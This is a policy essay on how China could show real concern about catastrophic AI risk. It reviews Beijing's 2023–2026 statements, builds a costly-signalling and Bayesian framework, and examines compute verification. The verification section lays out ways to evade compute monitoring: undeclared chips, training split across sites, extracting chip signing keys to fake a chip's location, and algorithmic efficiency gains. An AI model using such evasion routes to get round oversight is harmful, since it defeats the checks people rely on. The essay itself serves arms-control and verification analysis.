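# Costly actions China could take to show concern about catastrophic AI risk

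## What Beijing has said and done about catastrophic AI risk so far

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a mass scale. People could misuse an AI system to attack computer networks or to make a chemical or biological weapon. They could also lose control of a system, meaning that they can no longer steer, correct or shut it down. Chinese diplomats have warned about loss of control since at least 2023, and China's top leader, Xi Jinping, did so in a public speech in July 2026. Whenever China acts on AI, foreign governments, AI laboratories and analysts therefore have to judge what the action shows about its motives.

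It can be hard to tell whether a restriction on AI reflects concern about its risks. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba to discuss the security risks of their increasingly powerful models, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. One option discussed was to restrict foreigners' access to the best models, though the talks were early and the officials planned no enforcement. Such a restriction could be meant to prevent misuse, or only to keep valuable technology from rivals. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it unclear which motive was behind the discussion.

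Nearly everything China does in this field can be read in two ways. Its leaders may be concerned about catastrophic AI risk, or they may be engaging in diplomatic positioning, which means speaking and acting as if concerned in order to gain status, allies or concessions. They may also have both motives.

### What "AI safety" can mean in Chinese policy

Chinese promises of "safe and controllable" AI are hard to interpret, partly because both terms are ambiguous. The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", and officials often pair it with 可控, "controllable". Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

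In China, AI safety can mean controlling content to protect social stability. The country's 2023 interim rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and a chatbot that produces forbidden text about the Communist Party is unsafe in this sense, even if it is otherwise harmless. Safety can also mean protection from foreign technology. In this sense, a system is secure if no foreign government can cut it off or tamper with it, and the remedy is to build the technology at home.

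Criminal misuse ranges from fraud with cloned voices to attacks on power grids. The fear about loss of control is that an AI system will escape human direction, whatever its users intend.

Statements and actions count as concern about catastrophic risk if they address loss of control or misuse that could cause harm on a mass scale. A rule meant to keep models from helping to make pathogens is therefore much better evidence of concern than a campaign against AI-assisted fraud. Content control and technological self-reliance do not count, though they can have useful by-products. For example, an office that already screens models for political content could, with different staff, screen them for dangerous knowledge of biology.

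Even explicit references to human control can mean more than keeping control of an AI system. The day before Xi's July speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay in which, as Arcesati reads it, human control includes preserving human judgment and power, a broader and vaguer concern than a system that nobody can switch off. She sees one hint of the narrower concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk might be a flaw in a model's design. But she does not think it is clear from the speech whether China's leaders share the fears of AI safety researchers abroad.

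### Frontier models, weights and compute

The meaning of any Chinese promise would depend on a few technical terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers train one by having computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights effectively has the model and can run it, alter it and try to remove its safeguards without asking the developer.

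Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Chinese companies have favoured publication, with great success. Their models accounted for close to 60 per cent of US firms' AI use on OpenRouter, a popular online marketplace for models, in July 2026, according to The Business Times. Officials usually speak of "open source" (开源), which strictly would include training code and data as well, but publishing the weights is what matters for risk, because a developer can't withdraw files that thousands of people have copied, as it could withdraw a service.

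Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It comes from advanced chips in large data centres, and China is short of it. Washington restricts exports of these chips, and Poe Zhao of the publication Hello China Tech, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026), says the United States has "a clear lead" in chips and frontier computing infrastructure. Beijing has earmarked two trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years for a national network of data centres, The Business Times reports, while large American companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone. China's weakness in compute and strength in open-weight models give it reasons to favour some international rules and oppose others, whether or not it fears a catastrophe.

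### The record, 2023 to November 2026

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, made an early and fairly plain official statement on loss of control on 18 July 2023. He told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose its quotations to show that Beijing wants to coordinate, so the memo is better evidence of what officials have said than of how prominent the subject is in their speeches overall. The memo also lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which supported UN talks on an international institution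 to govern AI, and China's signature a month later on the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risk by about thirty countries including the United States.

On 21 January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that if countries continued their "reckless competition" in AI, "then we will see a 'gray rhino'", meaning a large, obvious danger that people ignore. In the passage that MIRI quotes, Ding blamed rivalry between states, did not describe the harm, and proposed rule-making under the United Nations. A government worried about runaway AI might say this, but so might one that mainly wanted its American competitor to slow down.

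In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, that wider consensus was needed on how to balance development and security. He also announced a Chinese-led body for international cooperation on AI, SpaceDaily reported.

That body came into being a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia and, according to DW, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. WAICO's stated purpose is cooperation on AI and its global governance, which could include work on catastrophic risk but does not commit the organisation to any. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy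 Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining traction.

Xi opened the conference the next day with an address that is the most important text in the record. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the second of his four "observations" is that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he spoke of the "staggering speed" of AI's advance and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati notes that this was his first known use of the term "loss of control"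 (失控) for AI in particular. He had mentioned it at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

But the speech's first observation, ahead of the one on risk, was that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Xi did not say that developers should keep a model's weights private once it reaches some level of capability, although open release is the only form of distribution that nobody can reverse. Schaefer concluded that China was not ready to give up open source, despite any safety worries, because the popularity of Chinese models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on them. Right after the sentence on human control, Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not name the United States, but the phrase closely fits the American chip controls.

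The specific pledges also concern access to AI. Over five years China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, open application centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. The passages on control contain no figure, deadline or institution. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the full text's sentences on open source and human control but drops the one on loss of control. This is thin evidence, since summaries have to drop something, but an official who regarded that sentence as the main message would probably have kept it.

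Two months later, the subject came up at the summit between Xi and President Donald Trump during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI (the Dialogue, from here on) and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts agree on both points but name the Dialogue differently. In a fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" about "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

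When a reporter asked about the American term, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson replied that China "respects" the US wording and takes the US position seriously, according to the state broadcaster's report, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026). The courteous reply did not confirm that Xi had agreed to anything. The Hong Kong news service etnet compared the two texts in *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* and found that the Chinese list of outcomes did not adopt the American phrase. Trump had announced the new name at the United Nations that same week, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, so a Chinese refusal to adopt it need not mean that Beijing doubts the dangers of very capable AI.

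The two governments differ more over what the talks are for. Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should jointly guard against the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Foreign Ministry's account in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*. In his July speech, Xi had also called for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and Trump ruled out any integration of the two countries' AI plans. Beijing can therefore keep calling for global rules, knowing that Washington will probably refuse them, so the calls commit it to little whether or not they are sincere.

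The November meetings added little in writing. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is narrower: Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". None of these accounts of the leaders' talks mentions a session of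 the Dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

### Why the record fits both readings

China has warned publicly about catastrophic AI risk, first through an ambassador and later through its head of state. It has also founded WAICO and opened talks with the only other country of comparable weight in AI. A leadership that feared catastrophic risk would plausibly have done all of this, but one that was merely positioning itself would also have had good reason to. Warnings about control demand little of Beijing. WAICO gives it a headquarters, 29 signatories and a say in future rules, and the Dialogue gives it standing as Washington's equal without restricting its laboratories. In a comment for DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real shift in emphasis by Xi, but also observes that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more to gain from showing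 foreign audiences that they share those audiences' concerns. Both motives sometimes appear in the same outlet. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* quotes Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, promoting China's open-source AI in July as the basis of "another order". Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* reports that in September the same account wrote that China and the United States must stand together against misuse and loss of control. Nothing so far has obliged Beijing to give up much that it values, such as secrecy, market share or speed. Acts that did so, and that brought little in return, would be much harder to explain as positioning.

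## How to test whether an action shows concern

To judge whether Beijing's concern is real, an analyst has to look at what China is willing to give up. Scholars of international relations call an action a costly signal if a state without the claimed motive would find it too costly to take. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that people cannot credibly reveal a private motive when others know they have reason to bluff, but a determined person can stand out by making a sacrifice that a less determined one would probably refuse.

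Much of this research deals with threats, where a state tries to prove that it would fight. Kydd (2000) applied the idea to reassurance and discussed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures at the end of the Cold War. In his model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. For AI, useful evidence would be a separating action, meaning one that a government would take if it were concerned about the risk but not if it were only positioning itself.

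### The test in five steps

1. Name the price. What does China give up, compared with what it would have done anyway? The price may be money, secrecy, market share or speed, and it matters who pays it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, argues that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders visibly put their own political position at risk. By that standard, a rule that hurts only exporters is weaker evidence than a policy that a Chinese leader would have to defend against angry colleagues.

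2. Subtract the side benefits and the diplomatic rewards. What remains is the net cost. Announcing draft export controls on advanced AI in October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry cited misuse and human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), but Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also wanted to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

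3. Ask whether outsiders can see the act, and whether they can see all of it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, sets a demanding standard. Outsiders should have high confidence that a developer's statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate, and a change of plan should be visible early enough for them to respond. He admits that the evidence may contain military or commercial secrets, which is a reason for even an honest government to hold some of it back.

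4. Ask whether China could quietly undo it. Beijing can repeal a published law, but other governments would notice. A safeguard inside a model is another matter. Trained refusals are cheap to remove, as Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out. A developer could therefore show inspectors a cautious model and use an altered copy the next day.

5. Revise the estimate. Judge how probable the act would be from a concerned government and how probable from a positioning one, then raise or lower the probability of concern to match.

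### When only a concerned government would act

A little algebra makes the subtraction in step 2 precise. Suppose that a government takes an action whenever the benefits it expects are at least as large as the cost. Let V be the value it puts on the catastrophic risk that the action averts, B the diplomatic reward, S the side benefit and C the cost. The government acts if

V + B + S ≥ C.

A concerned government and a positioning one may face the same cost, C, and receive the same praise, but they differ in V. An action therefore separates them if the total benefit is at least C for the concerned government and less than C for the positioning one.

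Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that V is 6 for a concerned government and 1 for a positioning one, that B is 3 for both, and that there is no side benefit. The concerned government will accept a cost of up to 9 and the positioning government up to 4. An action that costs more than 4 and no more than 9 therefore distinguishes them, because only the concerned government would take it. Both would take an action that costs 3, and neither would take one that costs 10.

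If the action also has a side benefit of 4, perhaps because it protects trade secrets, the highest cost worth bearing rises from 9 to 13 for the concerned government and from 4 to 8 for the unconcerned one. Both would now take an action that costs 5, so taking it no longer shows concern. Costs above 8 and up to 13 would still separate the two governments, but an analyst seldom knows how large a side benefit is. If it might be anything from 0 to 4, only costs above 8 and up to 9 separate them in every case, and few real actions will fall into such a narrow range.

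The algebra also applies to governments with mixed motives, which probably means most governments. If China takes an action with a net cost of 3, then it values averting the risk at 3 or more, whatever else it wants. An analyst can therefore learn something from the action without putting Beijing into one of two categories.

The assumption of equal diplomatic rewards may be too generous, because a government that seeks status probably values praise more than one that seeks safety. If B rises to 8 for the positioning government alone, with no side benefit, it too will accept a cost of up to 9, so no level of cost separates the two. Costly acts that Beijing did not advertise and that outsiders discovered by accident therefore deserve special notice, because the positioning government in the example would accept a cost of no more than 1 without praise or a side benefit.

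V depends on the action as well as on the government. For a concerned government, V is 6 only if the action reduces the risk. A signing ceremony doesn't reduce the risk, so V is zero for both governments, and the ceremony can't distinguish a concerned government from an unconcerned one, however much it costs.

### From an action to a probability

In practice nobody outside Beijing knows these quantities, so an action rarely rules out positioning, but it can make positioning less probable. How much less depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a concerned government is to take the action than one that is positioning.

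Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent probability that China's leaders are concerned (all figures here are invented). China then takes a moderately costly action, which the analyst would expect from a concerned government with a probability of 60 per cent and from a positioning one with a probability of 20 per cent, giving a likelihood ratio of 3. Of 100 governments in China's position, 30 would be concerned, and 18 of those would act. The other 70 would be positioning, and 14 of those would act. Concerned governments make up 18 of the 32 that act, so the analyst's new estimate is 56 per cent.

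A concerned government might have only a 25 per cent chance of taking a very costly action, compared with 2 per cent for a government that is just positioning itself. The action is then 12.5 times as likely from a concerned government, so observing it raises the estimated probability that the government is concerned from 30 to 84 per cent.

Inaction is also evidence. If China has had a fair chance to take the moderately costly action and has not, the analyst should count the governments that did not take it, 12 concerned and 56 positioning. The estimated probability that China is concerned then falls to about 18 per cent. The same calculation for the very costly action gives about 25 per cent. Not taking that action is only weak evidence against concern, because even a concerned government would usually decline to take it, perhaps for fear that the United States would pull ahead.

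| Invented action | Probability if concerned | Probability if positioning | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if China acts | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately costly | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% | 18% |
| Very costly | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 84% | 25% |

Several actions can be stronger evidence than one. A further independent action with a ratio of 3 would raise the estimate from 56 to 79 per cent, but independence is a strong assumption. If China announces a testing rule and a research fund just before the same summit, a single decision to please Washington could explain both, and the analyst should treat them as little more than one piece of evidence.

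### Four kinds of cost

Costs also differ in when a government bears them and whether they depend on what it does later. Quek combines these distinctions into four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds to AI.

A government ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would be penalized for breaking. China and the United States have both committed to keeping humans in command of nuclear arsenals, as The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* mentions. China's standing abroad would suffer if it were found to have handed a launch decision to software. The penalty at home is harder to judge because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, though Quek cites research suggesting that authoritarian governments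 also face public disapproval when they back down.

Sunk costs are incurred up front and cannot be recovered later. The CSET brief counts registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. A Chinese example is the interim rule that came with the draft export controls. According to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October 2026, including transfers already under way. The paperwork and delay are real burdens, but they fall mainly on companies. The ministries also benefit, because they can use the register to see who is exporting what.

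Installment costs arise in the future, whatever happens. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, which the owner must guard and maintain year after year. For AI, the CSET brief suggests lasting verification arrangements and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. China has made no such commitment. If it agreed to keep such accounts for its planned national network of data centres, it would use staff time and give up some secrecy every year. But a government can stop bearing these costs, so Quek thinks some of them need a tied-hands promise to back them up.

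A government pays reducible costs in advance and can recover them later, depending on how it behaves. Quek gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters when threatening war. If it goes to war, it recoups part of the expense because it loses fewer people. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to restraint. A state could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its commitment. If China did this with a large share of its scarce advanced chips, the signal would be hard to fake. However, Patell and Guest describe such arrangements as far outside normal security policy, even for the United States, and worry that a powerful state might take its property back by force.

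Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which country X threatens war unless country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. For three of the kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. With sunk costs, for instance, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at the low cost and 4.27 at the high one. With reducible costs, the average rose from 3.11 to 4.04 and then 4.95. Installment costs were the least effective, and even a high one did not make the threat significantly more credible than no cost.

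The participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat, and Quek told them the exact cost, which nobody will tell an analyst of China. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that low-cost actions would persuade foreign observers. Quek thinks a half-hearted signal may even reveal a lack of resolve.

### Later changes in power and intentions

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first out of fear. They name two problems that make any such promise hard to believe. They did not write about China, but both problems also apply to Beijing.

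The power-shift problem is that a cost large enough to bind a country today may look trivial once AI has made it much richer or stronger. For China, a more immediate version concerns compute. While China is short of advanced chips, Beijing could promise never to train a model above some enormous size and give up almost nothing. On the invented scale, with a diplomatic reward of 3 and no side benefit, suppose the promise costs 2 now and 8 once Chinese chipmakers have caught up. Both kinds of government would make the promise today, so it is poor evidence of concern until it becomes costly to keep. At a cost of 8, the concerned government would still keep it, since its limit is 9, but the positioning government would not.

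The type-shift problem is that intentions change. New leaders replace old ones, and power may change the ambitions of those who stay. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should rely on a signal only if the chance of such a change is no greater than what the rival would lose by acting against the danger now, divided by what it would lose if its trust proved misplaced. If the loss from misplaced trust would be ten times the loss from acting now, a chance of more than 10 per cent is too high. Good evidence of Xi's concern would therefore be weaker evidence of a successor's, unless the concern were built into laws, budgets and institutions that a successor would find awkward to dismantle.

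In their model, sunk and installment costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both want to avoid an attack, but the aggressive state wants this more because it intends to exploit its advantage afterwards, so it will match any payment a restrained state would make. This result does not carry over so easily to catastrophic AI risk, because payments in the model only affect beliefs. If China paid for serious tests of dangerous capabilities, it would also lower the chance of a disaster, and a concerned government would value that even if no foreigner heard about the tests. So sunk costs can be informative about concern for catastrophic risk, as long as the money goes into something that reduces that risk.

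Tied hands raise a different problem. Patell and Guest show that if the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, even an aggressive state will keep it, so keeping the promise no longer reveals which kind of state it is. That may be enough for someone who only wants the risk to fall, but it doesn't help someone trying to judge the state's motives.

Patell and Guest's proposals for American institutions don't transfer well to China. One is to give Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president who broke a commitment would face opposition at home. China has no legislature that can play this part. Patell and Guest leave open how other countries would have to adapt these ideas.

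### How the judgment goes wrong

The most likely mistake is to miss a side benefit. Side benefits usually show in a measure's scope, because rules designed for one purpose tend to fit another badly. For example, China's draft export controls cover solar technology as well as AI, though solar panels pose no danger of loss of control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the control list in recent years as a collection of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. A useful check is to compare the measure with what it would look like if reducing catastrophic risk were its only purpose.

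An analyst can make the opposite mistake by overlooking an action that outsiders cannot see. If Beijing told a company to stop training a dangerous model, foreigners might never hear of it, and some would take the silence as proof of indifference. In the example above, the absence of the moderately costly action lowered the estimate from 30 to 18 per cent. If outsiders would notice such an action only one time in three, not seeing one should lower the estimate only to about 27 per cent. Analysts tend to discover this mistake late, when a leak or a Chinese-language document reveals measures that were already in place. Press reports revealed the officials' talks with Alibaba and other companies in the summer of 2026, and there may have been other talks that were not reported.

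Some real, visible actions come from companies or local governments rather than Beijing. The CSET brief warns that companies may weigh costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of the country where they are based. If Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best model, it might be obeying an order, or it might simply want to charge for access. A city that opened an AI safety institute might be competing with other cities for central government funding. The signs that an action is not Beijing's are that no ministry has issued a rule, rival companies carry on as before, and the policy ends as soon as it stops bringing in money.

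Last, an observer may distrust China so deeply that they would accept no action as evidence of concern. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and found that costly signals influenced how leaders judged another state's resolve. But the leaders varied significantly in how credible they found the signals, depending on their foreign-policy outlook rather than their military or political experience. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of negativity bias among Americans, found that friendly and hostile signals of equal strength affect people's inferences differently. The distrust also has a respectable theory behind it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe the view of "offensive realists" that states must always assume the worst about one another.

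An observer who starts with a low estimate of China's concern can still learn from its actions. Someone who gives concern a probability of only 5 per cent should move to about 40 per cent after the very costly action in the table. But some observers mistakenly treat every action as equally probable from a concerned government and from one that is only positioning itself, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. They explain opposite acts by the same motive. If China publishes its weights, they say it wants to make the world dependent, and if it withholds them, they say it wants to protect its lead. Either explanation may be right, but an observer who would have accepted both is no longer using the evidence. Observers can avoid this by writing down, before Beijing acts, which actions would surprise them from a government that was only positioning itself.

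## Accepting verification of computing power and training runs

Letting foreigners check its data centres would be evidence against the view that China is only positioning itself, because the government would be giving up secrecy about a technology at the heart of its rivalry with the United States. Nothing it has agreed to so far goes in this direction. As War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, the Dialogue and the incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement.

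*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of evidence for confirming that China uses its declared computing power as it claims and for ruling out undeclared use, whether in known data centres or secret ones. The layers are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The same checks could support a cap on training or a milder rule, such as requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

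### What China would be agreeing to

The least intrusive step would be for China to declare its large data centres, stating how many AI chips each one holds, who owns them and what they are for. Beijing could do this at once because it requires no new technology, but it would reveal how many chips the country has. A declaration detects nothing by itself, but other governments could compare it with what they know from elsewhere, and leaving a site off the list would be a breach. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

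Other countries can make some checks from a distance without Beijing's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, and the method may fail for smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and human sources. China could promise not to interfere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited interference with the other side's monitoring.

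China could also let chips report where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal, the chip answers, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal is sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method would show whether chips had left their declared region and reveal little else. Its weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report. Anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips could be working in about a year. They wrote with American export controls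 in mind but expect the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

A chip's location does not reveal what it is doing, so China would also have to accept checks built into its hardware or attached to it. Some versions of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using them to make a chip log its own activity for confidential analysis. This method could have a very small margin of error, but both governments would have to trust the chip's supplier, and China might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, so that analysts can look for discrepancies with the declared work. Analysts can also use power meters and other sensors to estimate a site's total computing. They then repeat part of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to see whether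 the results match. If the declared work accounts for the whole total, the site had no computing left over for a secret training run.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder device, a limit on how fast data can leave a small group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for a large training run, in which groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limit, but they would not need to see any code, so the limit would expose less than a log or a tap.

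The devices are far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two trials. Amodo, a hardware firm which builds such equipment and so has an interest in the field, is creating a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Another method, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is meant to record what enters and leaves a cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more hopeful about the field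 as a whole. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, although others would require major investment.

Inspectors could start much sooner, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspections would expose more than a device would, because inspectors also see buildings, equipment and staff. Interviews and whistleblower channels are also ready, and they might uncover a secret project that no sensor would find. Their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

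The most intrusive step is to open the records of a training run, meaning its code, data, logs and saved intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then check how a developer trained the model as well as how much compute it used. One way to limit the exposure, described by Scher and Thiergart, is a sealed environment inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that foreigners could test a model without seeing its weights. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Poe Zhao, the analyst quoted earlier, says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Beijing would therefore be sharing with foreigners a power that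 it now keeps for itself.

### An example: checking for a run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose China and the United States agree that neither will secretly train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a threshold that also appears in Chinese draft rules. This is about 25 times the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

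If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the run uses 40 per cent of this, one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about 96 days on 30,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

An inspector checking for a training run at a declared site with 30,000 chips would look for a period of about three months when the chips worked together on one task. During that time, the site would draw about 30 megawatts with few pauses, and traffic between the chips would be heavy. At a site that answers users' questions, the load rises and falls with demand, and small groups of chips can work separately.

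An inspector can rule out the forbidden run without identifying every task. Over a year, 30,000 chips provide about 11 million chip-days, and the run needs 26 per cent of them, so the inspector has to confirm that more than 74 per cent went to something else. At a site with 10,000 chips, the run would take 79 per cent of the year's chip-days, so it is enough to account for slightly more than 21 per cent. These figures assume 40 per cent utilisation. If Chinese engineers could reach 60 per cent, the run would need only 1.9 million chip-days, and the inspector would have to account for more than 82 per cent at the larger site. For this reason, Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation among the problems researchers still need to solve.

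The accounts cover only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China. If China left 10,000 of these, less than 1 per cent, off its declaration, it could complete the run on them in about 290 days. The hidden site would draw about 10 megawatts, at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

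China could also split the run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train one large model together. Six such sites would have the 30,000 chips in the example, but each would draw no more than about 5 megawatts. If slow connections between the sites halved utilisation, the run would take 193 days instead of 96. A government that wanted to hide a model might well accept the delay.

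Better algorithms weaken the check most over time. If a new method produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the run would need only 10^25 FLOP, which a thousand chips could finish in about 290 days on about a megawatt of power. The run would also be legal, because the agreement limits the number of operations rather than the model's abilities.

| How the developer trains the model | FLOP | Chips | Utilisation | Days | Power of the largest site |
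|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly at one site | 10^26 | 30,000 | 40% | 96 | 30 MW |
| At one hidden site | 10^26 | 10,000 | 40% | 290 | 10 MW |
| At six linked sites | 10^26 | 30,000 | 20% | 193 | 5 MW |
| With an algorithm ten times as efficient | 10^25 | 1,000 | 40% | 290 | 1 MW |

A possible answer is to restrict research into better algorithms, but such research leaves few traces. Scher cites an investigation of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test which ones work at scale. Inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods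 if the team ran these tests on a large declared cluster, but not if it used a secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves and a covert project no longer needs human experts who might reveal it.

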